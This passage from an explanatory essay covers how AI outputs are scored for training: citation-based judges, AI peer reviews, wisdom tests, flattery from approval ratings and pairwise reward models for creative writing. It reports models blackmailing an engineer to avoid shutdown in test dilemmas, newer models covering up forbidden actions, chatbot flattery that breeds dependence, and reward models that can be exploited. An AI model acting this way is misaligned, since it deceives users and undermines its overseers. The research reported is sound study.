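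The best judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, where an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the papers swapped places. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, was right on 81.6%. The judge did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. It also picked the submission with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference, up from 76.8% before training. This improvement is evidence that citations and reviewers' opinions have something in common, at least in one technical field.

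Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper, the model writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on citations. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's opinion may not reflect the proposals' real potential.

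"Taste" overstates what the judge learned. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect, and cite Hume's idea of a joint verdict by qualified judges in support. But people who cite a paper may not be qualified judges in Hume's sense, and they may not admire it. In one example, the judge considers publication dates and "citation momentum", and chooses a paper on optimisation partly because such methods stay useful for longer. This is a good way to predict how often people will cite the paper, but it is weak evidence of whether the paper is insightful.

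Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about using predicted citations as a reward. The judge still outperformed its untrained version on 245 pairs of papers about similar topics, so it had learned more than which topics are popular. But the reward does not discourage the second model from proposing a fashionable study over a good one. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained a model with predicted citations as the reward. To avoid testing it with its own reward model, they compared its ideas with real past ideas for the same research goal, and gave more weight to comparisons with ideas that had proved influential. This is a better test, but its result is still an estimate because nobody could have cited the new ideas yet.

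### AI-written peer reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, forbids reviewers from using AI to write their reviews. Detection software nevertheless classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared one human review and one AI review for each of 9,000 papers. According to the abstract, the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3.

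The reviews differed more strikingly in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, 32% more likely to praise it, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, or whether a method would work on larger problems. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so the papers can't explain the difference, but the reviewers might, since people who hand their reviews to a machine may already be more lenient or more hurried. Abdulhai and colleagues also used a language model to classify the comments. The number of comments about clarity doesn't show how much clarity affected the score.

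AI comments on clarity seem to be worse as well as rarer. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) identifies clarity as AI reviewers' most consistent weakness compared with people, and originality and significance as relative strengths. Language models write fluently but may fail to notice when a paper is unclear, because they can follow explanations that would lose a human reader.

AI reviews can still be useful. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers' criticisms were less often correct than those of the best human reviewer, but the correct ones were more significant. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI reviews to human ones, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria,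 and 53.9% found them useful. Authors can use the good criticisms in a review and ignore the mistaken ones, which a training algorithm cannot do if it receives only the reviewer's score.

AI reviewers' scores can also depend on a paper's tone. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on versions of the same papers written to sound more or less confident. All six gave the more confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. The effect was small, and fewer than 4% of pairs differed by two or more points on the four-point scales. Human reviewers may well have the same weakness. But an author or a model in training that receives enough of these scores could learn to sound certain without having better evidence.

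### Three papers per candidate

AI also undermines the oldest metric, the number of papers. The habit of counting papers predates AI, and Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats a saying he heard from a colleague: "Deans can't read but they can count." When a paper took months to write, a long list at least showed that someone had worked hard, but Fortnow writes that AI has made it easier to prove theorems and write them up.

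He recommends a statement by a group of theoretical computer science faculty that proposes two rules for hiring. Committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

The first rule removes the reward for a fourth paper. It resists Goodhart's law better than a count does, because candidates can gain only by making their three papers better, or by making them look better to readers. The second rule guards against papers that only look better by requiring an examination of the candidate as well as the text. Both rules need committee members with the time and knowledge to read the papers, and those readers may still disagree about whose three are best. When Fortnow chaired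 a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he is not sure that every paper was read.

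## Rating wisdom

A rater who spends a few minutes scoring advice about a marriage or a career can only judge whether it looks wise. The person who follows the advice may not know for ten years whether it was good, and even then can't see how life would have gone otherwise. Understanding of a proof is much quicker to test, because a hiring committee can ask a candidate to explain it at a blackboard and know within the hour.

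Good advice may also be unwelcome. Someone who wants help wording a furious letter to their sister may need to hear that they shouldn't send it. In Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, describes telling people what is "hard to hear" as a way of caring for them. The person who hears it may not rate it as caring, at least on the same day.

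Raters sometimes lack the wisdom to judge an answer. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, students scored people's advice about a friend's unrealisable dream. They agreed acceptably on every criterion except "spirituality of disengagement", a Chinese criterion that the researchers thought the students probably couldn't comprehend. A professor of 35 and an editor of 33 replaced them and agreed well. This doesn't prove that the new raters understood the criterion, but a team that discards whatever its raters disagree about would have dropped it, even though the problem may have been the raters.

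### How psychologists measure wisdom

Psychologists have scored wisdom since the 1980s, when Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin defined it as expert knowledge about the fundamental matters of life. In their method, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a person hears a short description of a difficult life problem and thinks aloud about it. Raters then score the transcript on five criteria, as *Looking Beyond Linear* explains.

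In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) asked participants what a person could consider and do on realising that they had not achieved what they once wanted to. Ten trained students, two for each criterion, scored 94 people's answers from 1 to 7.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Correlation between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Understanding of people, relationships and how lives develop | .68 |
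| Procedural knowledge | Ways of dealing with life's problems | .72 |
| Life-span contextualism | Attention to a person's age and circumstances | .47 |
| Value relativism | Acceptance that people hold different values | .61 |
| Uncertainty | Awareness that life is unpredictable, and ways of coping with that | .53 |

These figures are well above the .31 for the untrained essay readers of 1961. Earlier Berlin studies reached even higher agreement, and Glück and colleagues suspect that middle-aged academics make better raters than students. Giving each criterion to a different pair was a sensible precaution, because it kept a rater's high score for knowledge from raising their score for uncertainty. A speaker's fluency could still have raised the scores of all ten raters.

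The criteria also reflect a particular view of wisdom. A preacher who was certain that one way of life is right for everybody would lose points on both value relativism and uncertainty, even if many people had lived better by following the preacher's advice.

Other psychologists ask people about themselves. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements about thinking deeply, reflecting on oneself and caring for others, such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." Foolish people may be readier than wise people to call themselves wise, so Ardelt included many unwise statements for people to reject, such as the idea that almost everyone is either honest or crooked. This helps only partly. One of the statements is that things often go wrong for the person through no fault of their own, and Glück and colleagues point out that someone may reject it only because they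 believe nothing ever goes wrong for them.

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, studies how wisely people reason in a particular situation, such as a quarrel with a friend. Signs of wise reasoning include admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering the other person's view and looking for a compromise. How wisely people reason depends a good deal on the situation. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, a 2022 review, people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it happening to someone else rather than to themselves.

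If all these methods measured the same quality, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. Glück and colleagues gave the same people the Berlin task and three questionnaires. Berlin scores correlated at .25 with Ardelt's scale, .23 with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale and .30 with the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory. Ardelt's scale and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale correlated at only .26 with each other, although both are questionnaires. The Self-Transcendence Inventory correlated more strongly with those two, at .58 and .50 respectively.

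Careless measurement can't explain such low figures. The Berlin total had a reliability of .85 and Ardelt's scale .86, judged by how well the parts of each score go together. The usual correction for unreliability is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

which gives .25/√(.85 × .86), or .29. Two measures of the same quality should come out near 1. Either most of these tests measure something other than wisdom, or "wisdom" is a name for several qualities that only loosely go together. For construct validity the result is bad in both cases, because a developer could train on any one of the scores and describe the model as wiser.

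The choice of test also affects what researchers conclude about wise people. *Wisdom and value orientations* reports five significant correlations with people's values for one questionnaire and six for another, but a total of one for three tests based on open-ended answers.

Glück and colleagues had some outside evidence, since acquaintances had nominated 47 of the participants as wise. These nominees scored higher than the comparison group on all four measures. On the Berlin task they averaged 3.17 and the comparison group 2.62, but the difference fell just short of significance after controlling for education and vocabulary, so the raters may have been partly rewarding educated speech. The questionnaires separated the two groups about as well as the Berlin task or better, which counts against the worry that wise people rate themselves too low, unless acquaintances had nominated them for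 their self-assurance.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Researchers who test language models have mostly scored something narrower than wisdom. *MORU*, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, gave ten models average scores from 67.6% to 84.4%. Both high and low scorers were good at offering practical suggestions but weak on intellectual humility. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* tests whether models can recover the premises or conclusion of a moral argument. A model judges whether each answer matches the original, and it agreed moderately with a human rater (kappa of about .52). The twelve models tested scored between .39 and .51, so the judge's errors could easily change their order.

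The most careful attempt is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which covers philosophical argument. It starts from the observation that philosophers rarely settle a question but often agree on which arguments about it are good. Raters therefore score critiques of a given text, without having to decide whether utilitarianism is true or whether people have free will. They score each critique from 0 to 1 for the centrality of its target, the strength of its attack on that target, correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and focus on a single issue, and also give it an overall score.

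One text presents an argument meant to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That critique got 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it "insightful".

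To test agreement, four to six people independently rated critiques from a set of 52, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. On a measure that combines the criteria, a rater's scores differed from the eventual group average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. The scores of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently, and only three remained large at the end. One of these was about how convincing an appeal to intuition was, and more discussion might never have settled it.

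When Cooper rechecked her scores, before seeing anyone else's, their distance from the final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Much of the disagreement therefore came from oversight, which a developer can reduce by paying raters to read twice. These raters took 5 to 15 minutes for even a short critique, so they were already much slower than people who score stories in under a minute.

The raters were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed, but people in a meeting do not always know why they changed their minds. They were also a small group with shared interests in decision theory and AI safety, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, which held 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings by August 2026.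 Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model trained on the dataset learns mainly one person's judgement.

Epoch AI reports models' results on this dataset as their correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the ratings contain errors, Cooper and colleagues expect a perfect judge to score only about 85. In August, the best models still scored well below that. Once models get close to 85, the score will stop being useful in the cases that matter most for wisdom, because a model that judged better than the raters would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong.

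The ratings can also be used to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used a few hundred rated critiques to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Before training, the model gave an average of 0.72 to model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less, and gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It scored 10% of equally bad critiques by people that highly. After training, it gave none of the bad critiques in either group a score of 0.9 or more. The improvement held when the critiques were reworded, so the judge had not just memorised phrases. Some of the original gap between model-written and human critiques may exist because the dataset's creators looked for model-written critiques that were hard for model judges. Nobody has yet reported using this judge to train a writing model, and its developers expect that such a model would find ways to exploit it.

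Judging arguments perfectly would not be enough to judge advice, because a person can win every argument about whether to leave a job and still be foolish to leave it.

### Why approval ratings reward flattery

Users who rate a chatbot's advice are judging answers that may criticise them. Suppose 100 users each describe a plan to put all their savings into a restaurant. If 80 approve of an encouraging reply and 55 approve of a warning, training on their approval makes the model more encouraging. This happens even if most of the restaurants fail, because users rate the advice years before the outcome is known. Asking 10,000 users would not help, because a shared liking for encouragement does not average out.

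Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In one of their experiments, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though the conversation had made them less wise on Grossmann's view of wise reasoning.

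OpenAI had already encountered this problem with ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI later said that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

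Developers can reduce flattery once they have a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise further training against ten known faults, including flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against. But a test has to specify what counts as flattery, and encouraging a nervous applicant may be flattery or good advice, depending on how able the applicant is.

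Uninvolved raters have less reason to prefer a flattering answer, and the finding that people reason more wisely about other people's problems also supports using them. But they know less about the user's life, so they may prefer advice that is sound in general but wrong for that user.

### Training on reasons and character

Another approach is to train the model on reasons instead of a score for each answer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's long account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training on it. Their main test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

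The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test. This cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team then tried training text less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. A tenth as much of this text worked at least as well as the examples with reasoning. It is surprising that practice in advising others carried over to the model's own conduct, since people treat other people's problems much more wisely than their own.

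In other experiments, the team trained models on invented articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, many depicting ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the reduction lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The process still used scores. A model judge removed examples in which the AI gave in to temptation. The team also tried selecting examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, but this worked even worse, apparently because that model was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations. In the most important step for the advice data, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it, without assigning a score. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Reinforcement learning followed,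 and Kutasov and colleagues stress that their methods do not replace good rewards. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell's *Scaling Laws* (2026), the constitution is used in both kinds of training, so it also influences what gets rewarded.

Seven months later, however, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of their test improved the test result without improving behaviour in broader audits. Their successes came from experiments on older models, whereas Lindsey was writing after newer models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

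The transfer Kutasov and colleagues measured was also from giving advice to refusing blackmail, and a refusal is much easier to score than wisdom. They did not follow up with anyone who had taken the advice. A model could pass all their tests and still tell the person with the furious letter to trust their feelings and send it.

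## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

A rater who only says which of two stories is better doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. Most reward models therefore learn from pairwise comparisons. Training still needs a number for each text, so developers have to infer the numbers from the raters' choices.

### What a comparison cancels out

If one rater judges stories A and B on one criterion, the Rasch model's terms for severity and difficulty count equally against both stories, so they cancel:

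(quality of A − severity − difficulty) − (quality of B − severity − difficulty) = quality of A − quality of B

A strict rater who would score two stories 2 and 1 and a lenient rater who would score them 5 and 4 both prefer the first. *UniCreative* adds that comparisons reduce the effect of the writing prompt. A story about a tax return may score lower than one about a shipwreck because the subject is harder, but two stories about tax returns face the same difficulty.

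Pairwise comparisons don't remove biases that favour one text over the other, such as a rater's preference for long stories, and a reward model can learn them. In *LitBench*'s Reddit data, the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, and a reward model trained on such pairs strongly preferred longer stories until the researchers balanced the pairs for length.

Scoring and comparing can also produce opposite results. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, tested several model judges. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.4-mini on a rubric, 83.0 to 74.9, but preferred Opus in only 9% of Opus's pairwise comparisons. This inconsistency doesn't show which method was right. *From Scores to Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence for comparisons. Its reward models trained on preferences generally did better than those trained to predict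 scores, but they judged the quality of recorded speech rather than writing.

### From crimes to school essays

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to build a scale from comparisons. He assumed that the impression an object makes varies around a typical value each time someone considers it. The closer the typical values of two objects are, the more often their order will flip from one judgment to the next, so the share of people who prefer one object indicates the distance between them. Thurstone had 266 students compare 19 crimes in pairs and used their answers to put the crimes on a scale of seriousness, although seriousness has no unit.

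In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for the same purpose, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used in 1929 to rank chess players. Education researchers later applied these methods to school essays and called the approach comparative judgement. Teachers choose the better essay in each of many pairs, without a marking scheme, and software turns their choices into a scale. In 2012 Alastair Pollitt, the method's best-known advocate, reported a reliability of .96 for children's writing, which ordinary essay marking rarely approaches.

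Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment disputed such figures in 2015. Pollitt's software was adaptive, meaning it paired essays whose estimated quality so far was similar, because close comparisons seem to give more information. But an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck then mostly meets other early winners, and seldom meets the weaker essays that might have beaten it and lowered its estimate. The estimates stay too far apart, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality. In Bramley's simulations, the formula could give a high reliability even when the verdicts were random.

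Comparative judgement also works without adaptive pairing, but it takes many readings. In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and .90 required 26 to 37. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average grade from 20 of the untrained essay readers of 1961 would have a reliability of .90 if all 20 read every essay. This is only a rough check because the essays were different, but it suggests that people don't agree much more about quality when they compare texts than when they grade them. The main advantage of comparing is that raters can read different essays without differences in their severity affecting the results.

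Developers of reward models collect far fewer comparisons per text. LitBench's training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, so each story appears in fewer than two pairs on average. That is far too few to rank those stories, but a reward model can still learn from them because it takes the text as input and is trained to detect what the winners in thousands of pairs have in common.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

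In the Bradley-Terry model, every text has a strength, a positive number written γ, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

A text twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this model to rank language models by their short fiction. For a reward model it helps to replace the strength with its logarithm, the reward r, because a reward can be any number, positive or negative. Substituting e^r for γ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

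P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give each text a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the better text an 88% chance. Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the total of a penalty, −ln P(winner beats loser), over all pairs. *LitBench* trains its standard reward model this way. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores the texts equally, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher, so confident mistakes change the model most.

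Three of the five readers prefer the strange story and two the careful one, so the verdicts have a probability of P³(1 − P)², which is highest when P is 0.6. The strange story's reward should therefore exceed the careful story's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is close to the 0.4 difference between their mean scores only by coincidence. If the readers had given the strange story 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 instead of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the difference between the means would have halved to 0.2. The reward gap would still be 0.41, because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference was.

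### Different readers, same reward

Suppose that 60% of the public firmly prefers the strange story and 40% firmly prefers the careful one. Now suppose that nobody has a strong preference, and each reader would pick the strange story 60% of the time. The reward gap between the stories is 0.41 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer would have to ask the same people twice, or record which rater gave each verdict and model the two camps separately.

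Individual voters' preferences may differ greatly from the pooled ranking. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who compared chatbots' answers. When they fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the chatbots to each person's votes, its average correlation with the ranking from everybody's votes was only .04. With Elo, the rating system used in chess, the correlation was .43. This large gap suggests that the .04 partly reflects the difficulty of fitting a ranking to one person's votes. But even .43 is low enough that many people's preferences could differ from the average.

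The model also equates the size of a difference with how strongly raters agree about it. Suppose readers are evenly split between *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch*, and 95% of them prefer a *Moby-Dick* with one mended page to the original. The mended version then gets a reward of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, above the original, seven times the gap between the strange story and the careful one. Since the two original novels have equal rewards, the model also predicts that 95% of readers will prefer the mended *Moby-Dick* to *Middlemarch*, even though one page would hardly change which novel a reader prefers. A reward model trained on many pairs may learn to give a large reward for removing blemishes, which raters agree about, and a small one for more important qualities that divide readers.

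Condorcet's cycles, which no set of single scores can reproduce, defeat the Bradley-Terry model too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, then each result calls for a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. But the three gaps have to add up to zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The closest fit to the cycle gives all three stories the same reward and so predicts an even split on every pair, though none of the pairs split evenly. A generative reward model that reads both texts together can reproduce the cycle because it outputs a preference for each pair instead of a reward for each text. The developer must still convert those preferences into rewards before training a writing model.

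Finally, the rewards have no natural zero, because adding 100 to all of them changes none of the predictions. *Rubric Curriculum RL* deals with this by fixing one model's rating at 1,000. Because the zero is arbitrary, a high reward for a model being trained to write only indicates that its text is better than the alternatives, which may all have been bad.

### Three tests of literary judgement

To test a reward model, researchers give it comparisons between texts it has not trained on and count how often it ranks the known winner first. The benchmarks LitBench, StoryRMB and WritingPreferenceBench do this for creative writing. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents StoryRMB, and *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench.

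| | LitBench | StoryRMB | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,480 pairs | 1,133 sets of four | 1,800 pairs |
| Who wrote the texts | People | Language models and some people | Language models |
| What decides the winner | Reddit votes | Model judges and human checks | Trained raters' scores |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Best general model judge | 73% | 66.3% | 68.7% (English) |
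| Best reward model | 78% | 75.0% | 81.8% (English) |

The best reward models on LitBench and StoryRMB had an advantage, because the teams that built those benchmarks also trained them on similar data.

**LitBench.** Reddit votes depend on timing as well as quality, since an older story has had longer to collect them. LitBench, from Stanford, therefore kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes. It also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear lead for the winner, and balanced the pairs for length. These precautions mattered, since a small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the timing rule, levelled off at 65% accuracy.

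Votes still reflect the taste of one forum, whose members like twist endings. One winning story, written to a 50-word limit, describes a singer who parts velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. The team found that winning stories tended to have more introspection and witty dialogue, while losing ones had more sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building. A reward model trained on these votes might well give a low score to a novel like *Moby-Dick*, which has a first-person narrator and long descriptions of whaling.

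The team also tested its reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 64 for each of 40 prompts. Then 46 paid readers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. They preferred the higher-scoring story 57% of the time (56.4% in the published version). This is a modest success, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. With only 40 pairs, a few unusual ones could have moved the result by several points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on the new ones.

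The reward model also did poorly on five other tests of writing quality that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had published. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. These tests mostly used edited drafts, many by language models. Training on Reddit evidently helps the model judge stories like those on Reddit but hardly helps it choose between two drafts of machine-written text.

GPT-4o had the best existing result on StoryRMB, picking the winner from four stories 66.3% of the time. If the three losers split the remaining choices equally, they get about 11.2% each, and the Bradley-Terry model then implies that GPT-4o would pick the winner over any one of them about 86% of the time. Xia and colleagues were therefore too harsh in taking the 66.3% as a sign that current models judge stories poorly. Scalar reward models, which output only a number, did much worse, scoring from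 14.9% to 49.7%. Four of the eight scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been rewarding something that the benchmark counts against a story.

That something may be a machine's style. In 509 of the 1,133 sets, one story was by a person and three were by models. The team assumed that the human story was the best, asked raters to confirm this, and dropped any set where the raters were unsure. Existing reward models did markedly worse on these 509 sets. In another 394 sets, four model judges ranked the stories and people checked the ranking. If the people couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. People ranked the stories from scratch in only 230 sets, about a fifth.

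So the benchmark measures agreement with model judges to a considerable extent. Xia and colleagues had a model score each story by a published method. Its scores identified the official winner 94% of the time among stories written by models, but only 54% of the time when a human had written the winner. Readers of fiction rarely agree as often as 94% of the time, so the first figure probably reflects one model judge agreeing with others.

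A separate test gives better evidence for their own reward model because it relied on human judgment. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. The new reward model's choice ranked above that of each of five older reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. The older models were weak baselines, however.

In an early attempt to train the reward model, the team used original human stories as the winners and model-written ones as the losers. The model scored below 30% on StoryRMB, apparently because it had learned to recognise human prose instead of good stories. The Bradley-Terry penalty falls when the model uses any feature that predicts the winner, even one unrelated to merit. The final version may still have a similar weakness, since one variant seemed to favour stories that mix very short and very long sentences.

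### The 81.8% result

Ying and colleagues designed WritingPreferenceBench to isolate matters of taste. They had 20 language models write poems, stories, speeches, advertisements and other texts in English and Chinese, and removed those with serious errors. Eleven trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication. The benchmark's pairs are based on these scores rather than on direct comparisons by the raters.

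Scalar reward models picked the higher-scoring text in 52.7% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while one generative reward model did so in 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative writing may require a model to reason before it decides, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the two figures suggest. The conclusion would matter if it is right, because developers could then train writing models better by changing the kind of reward model they use.

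The 81.8% score comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average of all three across both languages is about 65%. The scalar models' scores also vary widely. One of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is slightly above the largest generative model's 62.5% and too far above the 50% expected from guessing to be luck. So a scalar reward model can detect at least some of what these raters liked.

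The average for the scalar models also includes AceMath-7B, which was built to judge solutions to mathematics problems, not poetry. Its English results match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, in the average and in the standard deviation. They differ only for functional documents, at 48.0 against 49.0. Two unrelated models would not agree so closely by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and the doubtful Skywork row raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.9%, which is still poor.

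The benchmark's claim to have matched the texts for length is doubtful as well. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this difference, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790. Good stories may need to be longer, but a judge that always picked the longer text might also do quite well. Without knowing that judge's score, we can't tell how much of the 81.8% comes from taste rather than a preference for length.

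The choice of pairs also limits what the benchmark can show. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. In English, the preferred texts average 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected texts 1.6. The pairs therefore mostly match a text that raters thought publishable with one they thought predictable or formulaic. A reward model that fails on them is missing fairly obvious differences, but one that succeeds might still not help to choose between two publishable stories or to judge a story that some raters love and others hate.

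Some of the most dramatic figures come from very few pairs. Ying and colleagues point out that on Chinese poetry, AceMath's accuracy fell to 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma's reached 81.8%. Nearly all the results for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were about 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine.

Other results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. Among the general model judges that Ying and colleagues tested, those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest. On LitBench, training a generative reward model to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that reasoning improved accuracy on a fixed test, and that imitating another model's reasoning helped less than reinforcement learning did, which might explain LitBench's result. But the advantage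 reversed when the researchers used the judges to train a writer, so accuracy on a benchmark isn't enough to choose a reward model.

### Newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

| Judge | Correct | Contradicted itself when the order changed |
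|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |

The judges averaged about 58% with or without a rubric. With 263 pairs, each figure could be off by about six points, so the order of the middle three could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2 did clearly worse than Qwen3-32B, even though GPT-5.2 is much stronger at most tasks. The newest of these judges date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

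The two columns can be used to calculate how accurate each judge was on the pairs where it was consistent. A judge that contradicts itself when the order of a pair is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs, so it must have been right on about 72% of the others to reach 58.4% overall. The same calculation gives only about 55% for GPT-5.2. Keeping only the consistent pairs, as Li and colleagues at Alibaba did, would raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy to about 72%, but it would discard 62% of the pairs, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

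## What training does with the score

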